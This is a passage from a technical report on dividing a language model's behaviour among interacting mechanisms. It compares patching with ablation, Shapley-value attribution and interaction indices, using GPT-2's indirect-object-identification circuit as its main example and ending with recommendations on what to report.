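Recovery is the fraction of the difference between the two prompts' scores that patching restores. The gap is the absolute difference between recovery and the ablation effect, so it is not in logits. Khemais does not explain how the ablation effect was scaled, but it was presumably also divided by the difference between the two prompts' scores. For Mary and John, the scores differ by 14.57 logits, so a gap of 0.678 would be about 9.9 logits.

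These large disagreements don't measure the effect of the reference state alone. Patching added the normal activations to a reference run, while ablation removed them from a normal run. The two experiments therefore differ in both the reference state and the state of the rest of the network, so interactions could account for part of the gap. Patching activations from the reference prompt into the normal run would help separate the two effects, because it would differ from each experiment in only one of these ways.

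The search also made a gap more likely, because it selected sites for large patching effects and not for ablation effects. The gap was smallest for Lucy and Sam, the only version where the search failed to find enough of the mechanism. The study covers one task in one model, with five pairs of names. Khemais could measure an interaction between a head and an MLP block in only three of the five circuits, where it ranged from 7% to 33% of the sum of their separate effects. The study is reasonable evidence that patching and ablation can differ greatly in a trained model, but it doesn't establish how much they usually differ.

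Other work confirms that the choice of reference state can matter, although not always. To test circuits for completing code documentation, *Circuit Condensation* (2026) replaced the activations on all connections outside each circuit. The circuits were built to work with replacements from a reference prompt. With average activations instead, a circuit of 512 connections in Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while one of the same size in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92.

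*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports a case where the choice of reference state made no difference to accuracy. The paper studies how a model learns from examples to give answers that are one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3. Switching off the heads responsible reduced accuracy on this task to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%, whether the replacement was zero, an average or a value specific to each example. All three replacements therefore disable the mechanism, but their effects on the logits may still have differed, because accuracy can't register any further change once it reaches 0% or 100%.

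No reference value is neutral, and even zero is arbitrary. Li and Subramani list alternatives, including optimal ablation, which replaces an activation with the constant that minimises the model's loss. This is a sensible way to measure how much the model depends on a component's response to its input, but other reference values measure different things.

### Independent mechanisms or a local test?

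When pairs of similar prompts give small interactions, the mechanisms might be independent, or the prompts might be too similar for their dependence to show.

One argument for the first reading is that close pairs change only what the researcher wants to study. The three-name prompt removes both the repetition and the two names, so a large interaction arises partly because the right name is no longer there to copy. A researcher studying how a model distinguishes singular from plural may not care how its heads would interact on a completely different sentence. Truly independent mechanisms would also produce small interactions, as most of the Tracr programs show.

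The argument for the second reading is that dependent mechanisms would usually produce small interactions too, because any smooth function looks nearly affine over a short enough distance, unless its slope there is close to zero. The IOI results show that this matters in practice, since the same heads look nearly additive when the names are swapped but have large interactions when the names are unrelated. The same problem arises in Lewontin's narrow populations, where a large interaction can go unnoticed because conditions hardly vary.

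By default, it is safer to take a small interaction under a close pair as evidence only that the effects of that particular change are additive. A percentage for that change can be valid, but the small interaction isn't evidence that the mechanisms work independently in general.

Researchers could test the broader claim by measuring the interaction as a fraction of the total effect for a series of increasingly distant reference prompts. This fraction should stay near zero if the mechanisms are independent and generally grow if the function is curved. But even a distant prompt tests only one change, and positive and negative curvature can cancel over that change, as they did for the two mechanisms whose probabilities were symmetric around 50%.

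Niwa and colleagues came closer to such a test in their experiments on facts that change over time. They blocked attention to the year completely instead of replacing the year with a nearby one, and the two routes were still almost additive in three of the four models. That result is harder to attribute to a small change in the prompt.

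## Rules that divide the interaction between mechanisms

The reference state, the output scale and the inputs together determine the values in the four-run table. But if the interaction term I isn't zero, the researcher also needs a rule for dividing I between A and B before they have definite percentages.

### The free number in every division

A division of the total effect T is complete if the amounts for A and B sum to T. Because T is the sum of the two added effects and I, we can write any complete division as

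A's amount = (Y10 − Y00) + λI

B's amount = (Y01 − Y00) + (1 − λ)I.

When I isn't zero, every rule has a λ, equal to A's amount minus A's added effect, all divided by I. The formula therefore doesn't restrict how a rule divides the interaction. The four outputs don't restrict it either, because λ doesn't appear in any of them.

If λ is between 0 and 1, A's amount lies between its added effect and its removal effect. Some rules in use fall outside this range. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes "last-click attribution" in digital marketing, which gives all the credit for a sale to the last advertisement a customer clicked. Suppose a search ad alone produces 2 sales, a display ad alone produces 1, and both together produce 6, so that I is 3. Removing the search ad would lose only 5 sales, but if customers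 click it last, it gets credit for all 6, so its λ is 4/3.

Switching the mechanisms on one after the other sets λ to 0 if A goes first and to 1 if A goes second. Averaging the two orders, with weight w on the one where A goes first, gives λ = 1 − w. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) calls the results random-order values, and they add up to the total whatever the weights.

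One way to choose the weights is to use only orders that put causes before their effects. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) discusses a proposal of this kind by Frye and colleagues. If mechanism A comes before mechanism B in a network, this rule gives A 0% in the pure AND pattern, although removing A destroys the behaviour. In the pure OR pattern, A gets 100%, even though removing it changes nothing.

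### The Shapley value

Game theorists study a similar problem, which is how a group should divide money it earned together. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed giving each member the amount they add when the members join one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. With two mechanisms there are two orders, so λ is one half and each mechanism gets the average of its added and removal effects. In the table with outputs 10, 2, 4 and 0, A gets (2 + 6)/2 = 4 and B gets (4 + 8)/2 = 6, or 40% and 60%.

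With more mechanisms, the rule divides each term of the Möbius expansion equally among the mechanisms in it. For three mechanisms, A's value is

m(A) + m(AB)/2 + m(AC)/2 + m(ABC)/3.

The main argument for the Shapley value is that it follows from four premises, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists as follows:

- Efficiency: the amounts sum to the total effect.
- Symmetry: two mechanisms get equal amounts if swapping them never changes the output.
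- Null player: a mechanism that makes no difference in any combination gets nothing.
- Linearity: if one outcome is the sum of two others, each mechanism's amount for it is the sum of its amounts for those two.

Many papers call the last premise "additivity", but it concerns sums of outcomes and doesn't require the interaction term to be zero.

Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies all four premises for every possible set of outputs. The proof is easy to follow for two mechanisms. First, we write the table as a sum of three simpler ones:

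| | Y11 | Y10 | Y01 | Y00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A matters | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only B matters | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Pure AND | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

In the top row B is a null player, so A must get the whole 2. Similarly, B must get the 4 in the second row. A and B are interchangeable in the AND row, so they get 2 each. Linearity requires adding these amounts, which gives A 4 and B 6. Every other two-mechanism table splits the same way, with I as the size of the AND part, so λ must always be one half. For more mechanisms, the proof uses pure ANDs of every size.

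The theorem needs all four premises. If we drop any one of them, other rules become possible:

| Premise dropped | A rule that satisfies the other three | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shapley value | 4 | 6 |
| Efficiency | Give each mechanism its removal effect | 6 | 8 |
| Symmetry | Switch A on first | 2 | 8 |
| Null player | Divide the total equally among all mechanisms | 5 | 5 |
| Linearity | Divide the total equally among mechanisms that make any difference | 5 | 5 |

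So the theorem justifies an even split of the interaction only if all four premises are reasonable for the problem at hand.

### Payments and causes

Efficiency is a natural requirement for payments. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) uses the Shapley value to divide the energy used by requests that a language model serves together. The requests share some of the work, so the energy each one adds depends on the others. Someone has to pay for all the energy, so the charges should sum to the total.

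A logit difference, unlike a shared cost, doesn't have to be divided in full among the mechanisms that produce it. *Feature Importance* (2023) objects that it isn't clear why we should expect importance to add up when there are interactions. A joint effect can be definite without being a sum of individual effects. Requiring it to be such a sum assumes that each mechanism has a definite percentage of the effect, which is the point in dispute.

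Kumar and colleagues give the example of a beetle whose wings grow unusually long only at certain temperatures, and only if it has at least one of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, the Shapley value gives 2/3 of the outcome to the temperature and 1/6 to each mutation. This ranking is sensible, but the fractions obscure the simpler explanation that the temperature was necessary and neither mutation was.

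Symmetry is easier to defend. If A and B are interchangeable in all four runs, those runs provide no reason to give one a larger share, though other evidence might. For example, Holmes and Watson are interchangeable in the table for Moriarty's death, even if only Holmes fired. Symmetry is therefore reasonable for a claim about the table, but not always for a claim about what happened inside the network on a particular run.

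The null-player premise is the least controversial, at least when researchers intervene on mechanisms directly. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) warns that Shapley values can give importance to irrelevant variables, but this happens when analysts measure how well correlated variables predict an outcome. A mechanism that makes no difference under any intervention gets a Shapley value of zero. A dormant backup isn't a null player, because it affects the output when the primary mechanism is off.

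The drawback of interventions, as Kumar and colleagues point out, is that they can test a model on combinations that never occur in normal use, such as inputs where a third variable should be the product of the other two but isn't. The Shapley value gives weight to many such combinations. With ten mechanisms, only one of its 1,024 runs uses the intact network, and the others may put the network in states that never occur naturally.

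Of the rule's premises, linearity most affects how it treats interactions. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein that calls this premise "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Adding two unrelated games has little meaning. Adding outcomes makes more sense in a network, because a logit difference is one score minus another, and an average over prompts is a sum divided by the number of prompts. It would be awkward if the amount the rule assigned to a mechanism for the average outcome differed from the average of the amounts it assigned for each prompt.

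But the proof uses linearity to split a single output into an A part, a B part and an AND part, although the network may not contain three processes that match them. In the original table, A alone adds 2 and B alone adds 4, so they aren't interchangeable, and symmetry applies only after this split.

Without linearity, someone could argue that the stronger mechanism should get more of the interaction. Dividing the 4 units in proportion to the added effects would bring A's total to 3.3 and B's to 6.7. This rule satisfies the other three premises here, but it needs a separate rule for the pure AND, where both added effects are zero. I see no causal fact that would make the even split correct rather than the proportional one.

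Linearity also doesn't keep the shares the same when the output scale changes. The earlier rescaling of the outputs to 0, 1, 9 and 10 lowers A's Shapley share from 40% to 10%.

### Different relations with the same shares

Even if we accept the premises, a Shapley share leaves out how the mechanisms combine:

| Relation | Shapley shares | Loss from removing one mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Pure AND | 50% and 50% | 100% |
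| Pure OR | 50% and 50% | 0% |
| Additive, with equal effects | 50% and 50% | 50% |

The average of 0% and 100% is 50%, whether the removal effect is 0% or 100%. An engineer who reads "A accounts for 50%" therefore can't tell whether deleting A would remove all of the behaviour, half of it or none of it.

Northcott's objection to the analysis of variance also applies to this averaging. In his example, the new plants are the farmer's best choice, yet their Shapley value is zero.

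Dividing a product among its factors loses the same information. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies independent variables, each with an average of zero. If the researcher removes a variable by averaging over its possible values, every variable gets an equal share of the output, however large its value is. For example, when the output is 2 × 50 = 100, each variable gets 50.

For two mechanisms, reporting I alongside the Shapley values solves this problem, because readers can then calculate both effects of each mechanism. A mechanism's added effect is its Shapley value minus I/2, and its removal effect is its Shapley value plus I/2. In the example, A's Shapley value is 4 and I is 4, so A's added effect is 2 and its removal effect is 6.

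### The shares depend on the grouping

Suppose A and B form a pure OR, so each gets 1/2. A researcher then finds that B consists of two heads, either of which can produce B's effect alone. If the researcher counts the heads separately, there are three interchangeable mechanisms, and each gets 1/3. B's two heads together now get 2/3 of the effect, although the network has not changed.

The reason is that A gets its added effect only if it joins before both heads, which happens in a third of the orders. In the other two thirds, at least one head is already on, so A gets its removal effect. Splitting B into two redundant heads therefore changes λ from 1/2 to 2/3. If B instead consists of two heads that are both necessary for its work, B is fully on before A in only a third of the orders, and λ falls to 1/3. The same thing happens in the table with outputs 10, 2, 4 and 0:

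| How the researcher counts B | λ | A's amount | B's amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism | 1/2 | 4 | 6 |
| Two redundant heads | 2/3 | 4.67 | 5.33 |
| Two heads that need each other | 1/3 | 3.33 | 6.67 |

λ is k/(k + 1) with k redundant heads and 1/(k + 1) with k jointly necessary heads, so it depends on how finely a researcher divides the circuit. This is a serious problem in interpretability, where the boundaries between mechanisms are often unclear, though it does not arise in the additive case.

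Kumar and colleagues found the same dependence for redundant input variables. They note that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could reach different results if only one audit included an exact copy of a sensitive variable.

The Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory, avoids part of the problem. It averages a mechanism's effect over all on/off states of the others, weighting each state equally. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains that under this rule the values of two mechanisms sum to the value they would have as a single mechanism. In the OR example, B's two heads get 1/4 each, which matches the 1/2 that B gets as one mechanism. But splitting B lowers A's value from 1/2 to 1/4, so the three values sum to only 3/4 of the total.

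### Where the rule is useful

These objections apply to reading a Shapley share as a fact about how much a mechanism caused. The rule is still useful because it is explicit, and two researchers with the same runs and the same grouping will get the same numbers. It also avoids an arbitrary choice of order, which researchers might otherwise leave unreported when they publish a percentage.

Researchers sometimes need weights to combine scores from several mechanisms. For example, *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) scores the connections into an attention head through three channels: queries and keys, which determine where the head attends, and values, which determine what it copies. It then weights the channels by their Shapley values, which takes eight combinations of normal and reference activations per head. This is a reasonable convention for a search method, and researchers can check the resulting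 circuit independently.

Such a rule can also help decide which attention heads to prune, meaning delete to make a model smaller. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) ranks heads for this purpose. Computing exact values for the 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 would require evaluating 4,096 combinations, so the paper keeps only the individual and pair terms, gives half of each pair's interaction to each head, and prunes the heads with the lowest totals.

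Ranking mechanisms by Shapley value tends to preserve redundant ones. Suppose A and B can each produce an effect of 10 alone but add nothing to each other, while C adds 3 regardless. The Shapley values are 5, 5 and 3, so deleting the lowest-ranked mechanism first removes C and loses 3, although deleting only A would lose nothing. Ranking by removal effect puts A and B last, at zero, but deleting both would lose 10. With either ranking, researchers still need to run the pruned network to see what it can do.

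### Scores for pairs and larger groups

Researchers can also publish an interaction index, which gives scores to pairs of mechanisms as well as to individuals. The difficulty is that the four premises no longer determine a single answer. Tsai and colleagues explain that many indices satisfy natural extensions of all four, so each proposal has to add a condition or give one up. Three of the best known are:

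- The Shapley interaction index. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) credits its first axioms to Grabisch and Roubens in 1999. Individual scores are the ordinary Shapley values. A pair's score is the average of its interaction term over the states of the other mechanisms, with the pair joining as a single unit in a random order.
- The Shapley-Taylor index, from Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. When it covers individuals and pairs, an individual's score is its added effect with everything else off. A pair's score is its interaction term averaged over all orders, measured each time with the mechanisms that come before both members switched on.
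- Faith-Shap, the index that Tsai and colleagues propose. It finds the individual and pair scores whose sums best predict the outputs of all the combinations. The prediction has to be exact when everything is on and when everything is off.

Their differences are clear in a three-way AND, where the output is 1 if A, B and C are all on and 0 otherwise:

| Index | Each mechanism | Each pair | Sum of all six scores |
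|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |

The Shapley interaction scores exceed the total because the individual scores already sum to 1 before we count any pairs. Shapley-Taylor gives individual mechanisms a score of zero, since none of them does anything alone, and divides the effect among the pairs. Faith-Shap gives each mechanism a negative score, even though no mechanism ever lowers the output, because the negative scores improve the overall fit. With two mechanisms on, the true output is 0. The Faith-Shap scores predict 1/2 − 2/6 = 1/6, while the Shapley-Taylor scores predict 1/3.

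The indices disagree more strikingly on a majority vote, where the output is 1 when at least two of three mechanisms are on. Shapley-Taylor gives 0 to each mechanism and 1/3 to each pair, while Faith-Shap gives 1/3 to each mechanism and 0 to each pair. The vote therefore appears to be pure interaction under Shapley-Taylor and purely additive under Faith-Shap. They disagree because each pair has an interaction of +1 when the third mechanism is off and −1 when it is on, and the indices weight these two values differently.

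Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that a single signed score for a pair mixes redundancy with cooperation. They ran all 1,024 on/off combinations of ten heads from the IOI circuit and recorded the largest positive and largest negative interaction that each pair reached. When an induction head was paired with each of the four S-inhibition heads, the positive and negative extremes averaged 0.383 and 0.003 in size, so these pairs were AND-like almost regardless of the other heads. For pairs of name movers, the averages were 0.272 and 0.165, which suggests that whether two name movers cooperate or replace each other depends on which other heads are on. Averaging the positive and negative interactions would make such a relation look weaker than it is.

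With only two mechanisms, all three indices give the pair the same score, I. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap also give A and B their added effects, so these two indices leave the interaction undivided.

### Apportioning responsibility after the fact

Luo and colleagues defend an even split for a different kind of question. A worker who smoked and was exposed to asbestos has developed lung cancer. How much of the responsibility belongs to each exposure? The answer depends on what would have happened to this worker without one or both exposures, which nobody can observe. They therefore list the possible cases and assign responsibility in each:

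| The worker would have developed cancer | Smoking | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Only with both exposures | 50% | 50% |
| With either exposure | 50% | 50% |
| Only with smoking | 100% | 0% |
| Only with asbestos | 0% | 100% |
| With neither exposure | 0% | 0% |

An exposure's average causal responsibility is its share averaged over the cases, with each case weighted by its probability given that the worker had both exposures and developed cancer. The remaining responsibility belongs to background factors, such as genetic susceptibility.

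The calculation rests on several assumptions. Neither exposure influences the other. There is no confounding, meaning that differences in risk between the exposure groups reflect the exposures themselves, if necessary after adjusting for measured factors. Neither exposure ever prevents cancer, an assumption known as monotonicity. Finally, causes that are both active share responsibility equally. Under these assumptions, with smoking as A and asbestos as B,

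smoking's responsibility = (Y11 + Y10 − Y01 − Y00) / (2 × Y11).

This is smoking's Shapley value divided by the whole risk, Y11, instead of by the total effect. In data from a Norwegian county, the risk of lung cancer was 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking, 0.67% with asbestos and 4.51% with both. The interaction term is 3.01 percentage points, and dividing it evenly between the two exposures gives smoking 51.77% of the responsibility, asbestos 45.57% and background factors 2.66%.

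The four risks don't determine how common each case is. Among workers with both exposures and cancer, between 67% and 79% needed both exposures, and up to 12% would have developed cancer with either one alone. Luo and colleagues prove that this uncertainty doesn't affect the result. With the four risks fixed, each additional worker in the "either" row means one more in the "both" row and one fewer in each single-exposure row. Smoking gains two half shares and loses one full share, so its total stays the same.

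This is a real advantage of the even split, but it is a statistical one. It makes the answer computable from the available data without showing that each exposure did half the work when both were necessary. Luo and colleagues are open about this and try other rules on the same data:

| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active causes share equally | 52% | 46% | 3% |
| More responsibility for background factors | 33% | 30% | 37% |
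| More responsibility for smoking | 61–62% | 35–36% | 2% |
| More responsibility for the workplace | 40–41% | 56–57% | 2% |

The rule determines which exposure bears more responsibility. Luo and colleagues leave the choice of rule to experts in the relevant field, such as law. An earlier companion paper, *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (2026), uses the even split to divide responsibility between a tobacco company and an asbestos company. In *Sienkiewicz v. Greif* (2011), by contrast, the UK Supreme Court assigned full responsibility for a case of mesothelioma to asbestos exposure at work, although that exposure had raised the risk by only about 18%.

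The method would be partly unnecessary in a neural network, because researchers can run the same prompt in all four states and, for a right-or-wrong answer, see directly which row of the table applies. Some of its assumptions would also fail, because mechanisms often influence each other and can make the right answer less likely. Only the 50% rule for joint causes would carry over, and repeating the runs can't test it.

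### The question behind each value of λ

λ does have a causal interpretation if we stop requiring the amounts to sum to the total. Suppose someone is about to switch A on, and B will be on with probability p. The expected change is A's added effect plus p × I, so λ is the probability that B is on. The right value then depends on the situation:

| Rule | λ for A | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
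| A's added effect | 0 | How much would A contribute without B? |
| A's removal effect | 1 | How much would the intact network lose without A? |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | How much would A add on average if B were equally likely to be on or off? |
| Equal responsibility for active causes | 1/2 | How should we divide responsibility for an outcome if joint causes count equally? |

If q is the probability that A is on when B is switched on, the two expected changes sum to T − I + (p + q)I. This sum equals the total effect only if p + q = 1. The Shapley value meets this condition by setting both probabilities to one half. In a network running normally, however, both mechanisms are on, so p and q are both 1. The relevant effects are then the removal effects, which sum to T + I.

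## What to report instead of a single percentage

A rule can assign each of two mechanisms a share of their interaction, but readers need the underlying measurements, not the resulting percentages, to know what would happen if someone switched one mechanism off. Two mechanisms have only four on/off combinations, so a paper can report the output for each and explain what the outputs imply.

### The circuit and the other heads

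The IOI circuit is a good case to work through because its interaction with the rest of GPT-2 small is large and the measurements are precise. Let A be the circuit's 26 heads and B the other 118. Measured relative to the intact network's logit difference, the four outputs from Vaidvanathan and colleagues are:

| | Other heads on | Other heads off |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit on | 0 | −1.44 |
| Circuit off | −4.75 | −3.68 |

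The circuit's removal effect is the drop in the left column, 4.75. Its added effect is the difference in the right column, 3.68 − 1.44 = 2.24. The rows give the effects of the other heads. With the circuit on, they raise the output by 1.44. With it off, they lower the output by 1.08 (1.07 from the rounded figures). Dividing by the total effect of 3.68 gives the shares:

| | Added effect | Removal effect | Shapley value |
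|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 2.24 (61%) | 4.75 (129%) | 3.50 (95%) |
| Other heads | −1.08 (−29%) | 1.44 (39%) | 0.18 (5%) |

Only the Shapley values sum to 100%, but they are also the most misleading figures in the table. The other heads' share of 5% makes them look unimportant because it is the average of two substantial effects, 39% and −29%, that nearly cancel.

Some comparisons come out the same in all three columns. The circuit's effect exceeds that of the other heads by about 3.3 logits, and its share is always more than half. A paper can report both results without choosing a rule.

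For the rest, it could print this sentence:

> A head is "off" when its output is replaced with its output from a paired prompt with three unrelated names. On 1,000 IOI prompt pairs, turning on all 144 heads in GPT-2 small raises the logit difference by 3.68 ± 0.15. Turning on the 26 circuit heads raises it by 2.24 (61% of that total) when the other 118 heads are off and by 4.75 ± 0.14 (129%) when they are on. Turning on the other heads lowers it by 1.08 when the circuit is off and raises it by 1.44 ± 0.08 when the circuit is on. The interaction, Y11 − Y10 − Y01 + Y00, is +2.52 ± 0.08. Margins are 95% confidence intervals.

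That is too long for an abstract, which could instead say, "The circuit supplies 61% of the heads' joint effect when the other heads are off and 129% when they are on."

### What each item tells the reader

The four outputs come first because a reader can calculate everything else from them. A paper should print their values as well as the losses, since the losses don't show which name has the higher logit. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 on similar sentences. If the intact model here had about the same difference, the two names would have almost equal logits with every head off, and the wrong name's logit would be about 1.2 higher with only the circuit off.

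Each output and effect needs a confidence interval, and researchers should calculate the interaction on each prompt before averaging. If the three losses came from separate samples of prompts, their margins of 0.14, 0.08 and 0.15 would combine into a margin of about 0.22 for the interaction. The actual margin is 0.08, because the losses come from the same prompts and tend to rise and fall together. For the same reason, a reader can't calculate the missing margins on the 2.24 and the 1.08 from the ones in the sentence.

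Researchers who report an interaction term need to give its formula, or at least say what a positive value means. Vaidvanathan and colleagues define the interaction on losses, so they report −2.52 for the circuit and the other heads. A reader who took −2.52 to be I would conclude that the other heads duplicate the circuit's work, when they actually help only if the circuit is on.

The range from a mechanism's added effect to its removal effect shows how much its share depends on the other mechanism. It is not a confidence interval, because testing more prompts would narrow the margin of error on each figure but would not make the two figures converge. Readers could mistake "61–129%" for a confidence interval, so it is better to write "61% with the other heads off and 129% with them on".

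With more than two mechanisms, a report of a conditional effect has to specify the state of all the others. In the intact network, the backup head L11H2 has a removal effect of −0.36. That effect is −0.35 when only L9H9, the name mover with the largest added effect, is off, and +0.24 when all three name movers are off. "L11H2's effect when name movers are off" could therefore mean either −0.35 or +0.24.

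If the effects differ between classes of input, researchers should report the four outputs separately for each class. In Niwa and colleagues' results, for example, one route supplied most of the gain for political positions but less than half for sports teams. Researchers should define the classes by something they know before the test, such as the type of fact or the position of the answer. If they sort the prompts by the measured interaction instead, they will find a class with a positive interaction and one with a negative interaction whenever the prompts differ in sign.

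Finally, the paper has to state the output scale and the reference state. Wang and colleagues reported that mean-ablating everything outside the circuit reduced the logit difference by 0.46, or 13% of its intact value. The loss in the later study was 1.44, more than three times as large, but that study replaced each output with the one from a paired prompt instead of an average, and it switched off whole heads at every position in the text. Without these details, the two results would look like a failed replication, because they sound like the same test on the same model.

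### When average interactions cancel

Suppose that A and B form a pure AND on half of the inputs and a pure OR on the other half, with a total effect of 4 on both:

| | Y11 | Y10 | Y01 | Y00 | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| Second half | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Average | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The averages exactly match those of two additive mechanisms with equal effects. Each mechanism has a 50% share in either order, and a confidence interval around the average interaction would correctly include zero. But on every input, switching off A removes either all of the effect or none of it.

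To detect this, a paper can report the standard deviation of I across inputs, the fractions of inputs on which I is clearly positive and clearly negative, or the average absolute value of I. Random error should inflate that average very little, because a network normally gives the same output each time it runs on the same input, which makes the interaction on one prompt, with a given reference prompt, close to exact. In most sciences the inflation would be larger, because even a true interaction of zero would rarely measure as zero.

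The interaction between the circuit and the other heads has a mean of 2.52, and the margin of 0.08 over 1,000 pairs implies a standard deviation of about 1.3. If the values are roughly bell-shaped, the interaction is positive on nearly all pairs. The average is therefore a fair description of the interaction's sign, but not of its size on a particular prompt.

The total effect varies more, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 around a mean of 3.68. It must be small on some pairs, where dividing by it would give very large or negative percentages. It is therefore safer to divide the average effects than to average the percentages from individual pairs, and to describe the variation between prompts in logits.

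L11H2's interaction with the rest of the network as a whole is close to zero on average, and its standard deviation is only about 0.08, so it is close to zero on most prompts too. This rules out cancellation across inputs, but the head's interactions with different components could still cancel each other. Measuring how much the head depends on the name movers therefore requires testing them specifically.

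### Giving one share to a group

If two mechanisms interact strongly with each other but not with anything else, a researcher can treat them as one. Suppose A and B form a pure AND that contributes 6, and C adds 4 regardless of A and B, for a total of 10. A and B could each have any share from 0% to 60%, but together they account for exactly 60%, and C accounts for 40%.

To test such a group, the researcher switches A and B on or off together and measures the four combinations of the group and C. The interaction between the group and C should be close to zero. If it isn't, the group's share has the same problem as the separate shares.

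A single share for the group also leaves out how its members combine. If A and B formed a pure OR that contributed 6, the group would still have 60%, but deleting A alone would leave the output unchanged instead of lowering it by 6. So a paper that merges two mechanisms should still report their four outputs, perhaps in an appendix.

The name movers and backup name movers are good candidates for merging. In the tests by Gong and colleagues, switching off both groups together caused a loss of 1.30 logits, which is 1.9 times the sum of the eleven heads' separate effects. This joint loss shows much better how much the model depends on these heads than the loss from switching off either group alone. It is still only the effect of removing them, because the eleven heads may interact with the rest of the network.

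That limitation is serious in the IOI circuit. The S-inhibition heads and the nine heads that detect the repeated name look like another natural group, because all 36 pairs between them are AND-like. But the S-inhibition heads also interact with the two negative name movers, and those eight interaction terms sum to −2.62. If we add the negative name movers to the group, we have to add the name movers too, because they determine whether L10H7 helps or harms the task. Eventually the group includes the whole circuit, which has an interaction of 2.52 with the heads outside it. Adding those heads as well gives a group of all 144 heads, whose share is 100% by definition.

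Merging whichever heads interact most is also risky. Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that independent evidence supported the IOI groups, and that interactions are hard to interpret if a function is spread thinly over many components. A group formed only from large interaction terms might have no common function, and its share would then be well defined but explain little.

### A model from epidemiology

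When one cause also affects another, epidemiologists can report the interaction between them separately. Tyler VanderWeele's four-way decomposition divides the total effect of an exposure into parts due to mediation alone, to interaction between the exposure and the mediator alone, to both, or to neither. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the formulas.

Let A be the exposure and B the mediator. Use the outputs 10, 2, 4 and 0 from this report's first example, but suppose now that the researcher holds B fully on or fully off in each run. Left to itself, B is on for 50% of inputs when A is off (M0 = 0.5) and for 75% when A is on (M1 = 0.75). The average output is then 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8 with A on, and 0.5 × 4 = 2 with A off, so A's total effect is 6. It has four parts:

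| Part | Formula | Value | Source of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | Y10 − Y00 | 2 | A acting without B |
| Reference interaction | I × M0 | 2 | A combining with B where B is on anyway |
| Mediated interaction | I × (M1 − M0) | 1 | A combining with B where A has turned B on |
| Pure indirect effect | (Y01 − Y00) × (M1 − M0) | 1 | B acting by itself where A has turned it on |

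Readers can add up the parts that answer their question. Two of the six units, or 33%, come from A turning B on. Three units, or 50%, involve an interaction. Holding B off would eliminate four units, or 67%. The percentages sum to more than 100% because some units are counted more than once.

The parts of the decomposition depend on what counts as "off" for B. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* shows that the reference interaction is zero if the mediator's fixed reference level is the level it would have without the exposure. Activation patching from a reference prompt meets this condition because a component's off state is its own activation on that prompt, so the decomposition for patching has only three parts (PIE, PDE and INT). If "off" means setting the activation to zero instead, the reference interaction can be nonzero. A full decomposition then takes six runs, three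 on each prompt, with the component in its normal, reference-prompt and zero states.

*Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*, written for clinical researchers, explains that studying mediation and interaction separately gives inaccurate estimates when a variable both carries an exposure's effect and interacts with the exposure. Traditional mediation methods assume that there is no such interaction. Mediated interaction is the least intuitive part of the decomposition, and analysts often treat it as a nuisance. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, use three hypothetical examples to argue that it can be clinically important. Vaidvanathan and colleagues take the same view of interactions in neural networks.

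The format is a good model for interpretability papers because it doesn't divide credit between A and B. For the IOI heads, a similar table would split the joint effect of 3.68 logits into 2.24 from the circuit alone (61%), −1.08 from the other heads alone (−29%) and 2.52 from their interaction (68%). The percentages sum to 100% without assigning the interaction to either group, but they are harder to read than the values in logits because one part is negative.

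### How many runs it takes

A complete table for n mechanisms requires 2ⁿ runs per prompt. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads, that is about 2 × 10⁴³ runs, too many to carry out.

The usual compromise is to measure only pairs. The 144 heads form 144 × 143 / 2 = 10,296 pairs. Adding one intact run and 144 single ablations gives 10,441 runs per prompt, or about 10 million for 1,000 prompts. This is feasible for a small model, but Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and therefore 523,776 pairs.

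Stopping at pairs treats every larger interaction as zero. If any one of three mechanisms is enough to produce the output, switching off one or two of them causes no loss. The additive-plus-pairs model therefore predicts no loss from switching off all three, when the actual loss is 100%.

The name movers and L11H2 may be a real example of this. L11H2's interaction with L9H9 is indistinguishable from zero, but its interaction with all three name movers together is −0.60. The difference could come from its pairwise interactions with the other two name movers or from interactions among three or four heads. Measuring the three pairs would not separate the three-way terms from the four-way term.

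When a researcher cares about only one known group of heads, conditional co-ablation avoids the problem, because it measures the sum of a head's interactions of every order with that group. Gong and colleagues need 284 evaluations to score all 141 heads outside the name movers this way. The results don't show which name movers are responsible for a head's score.

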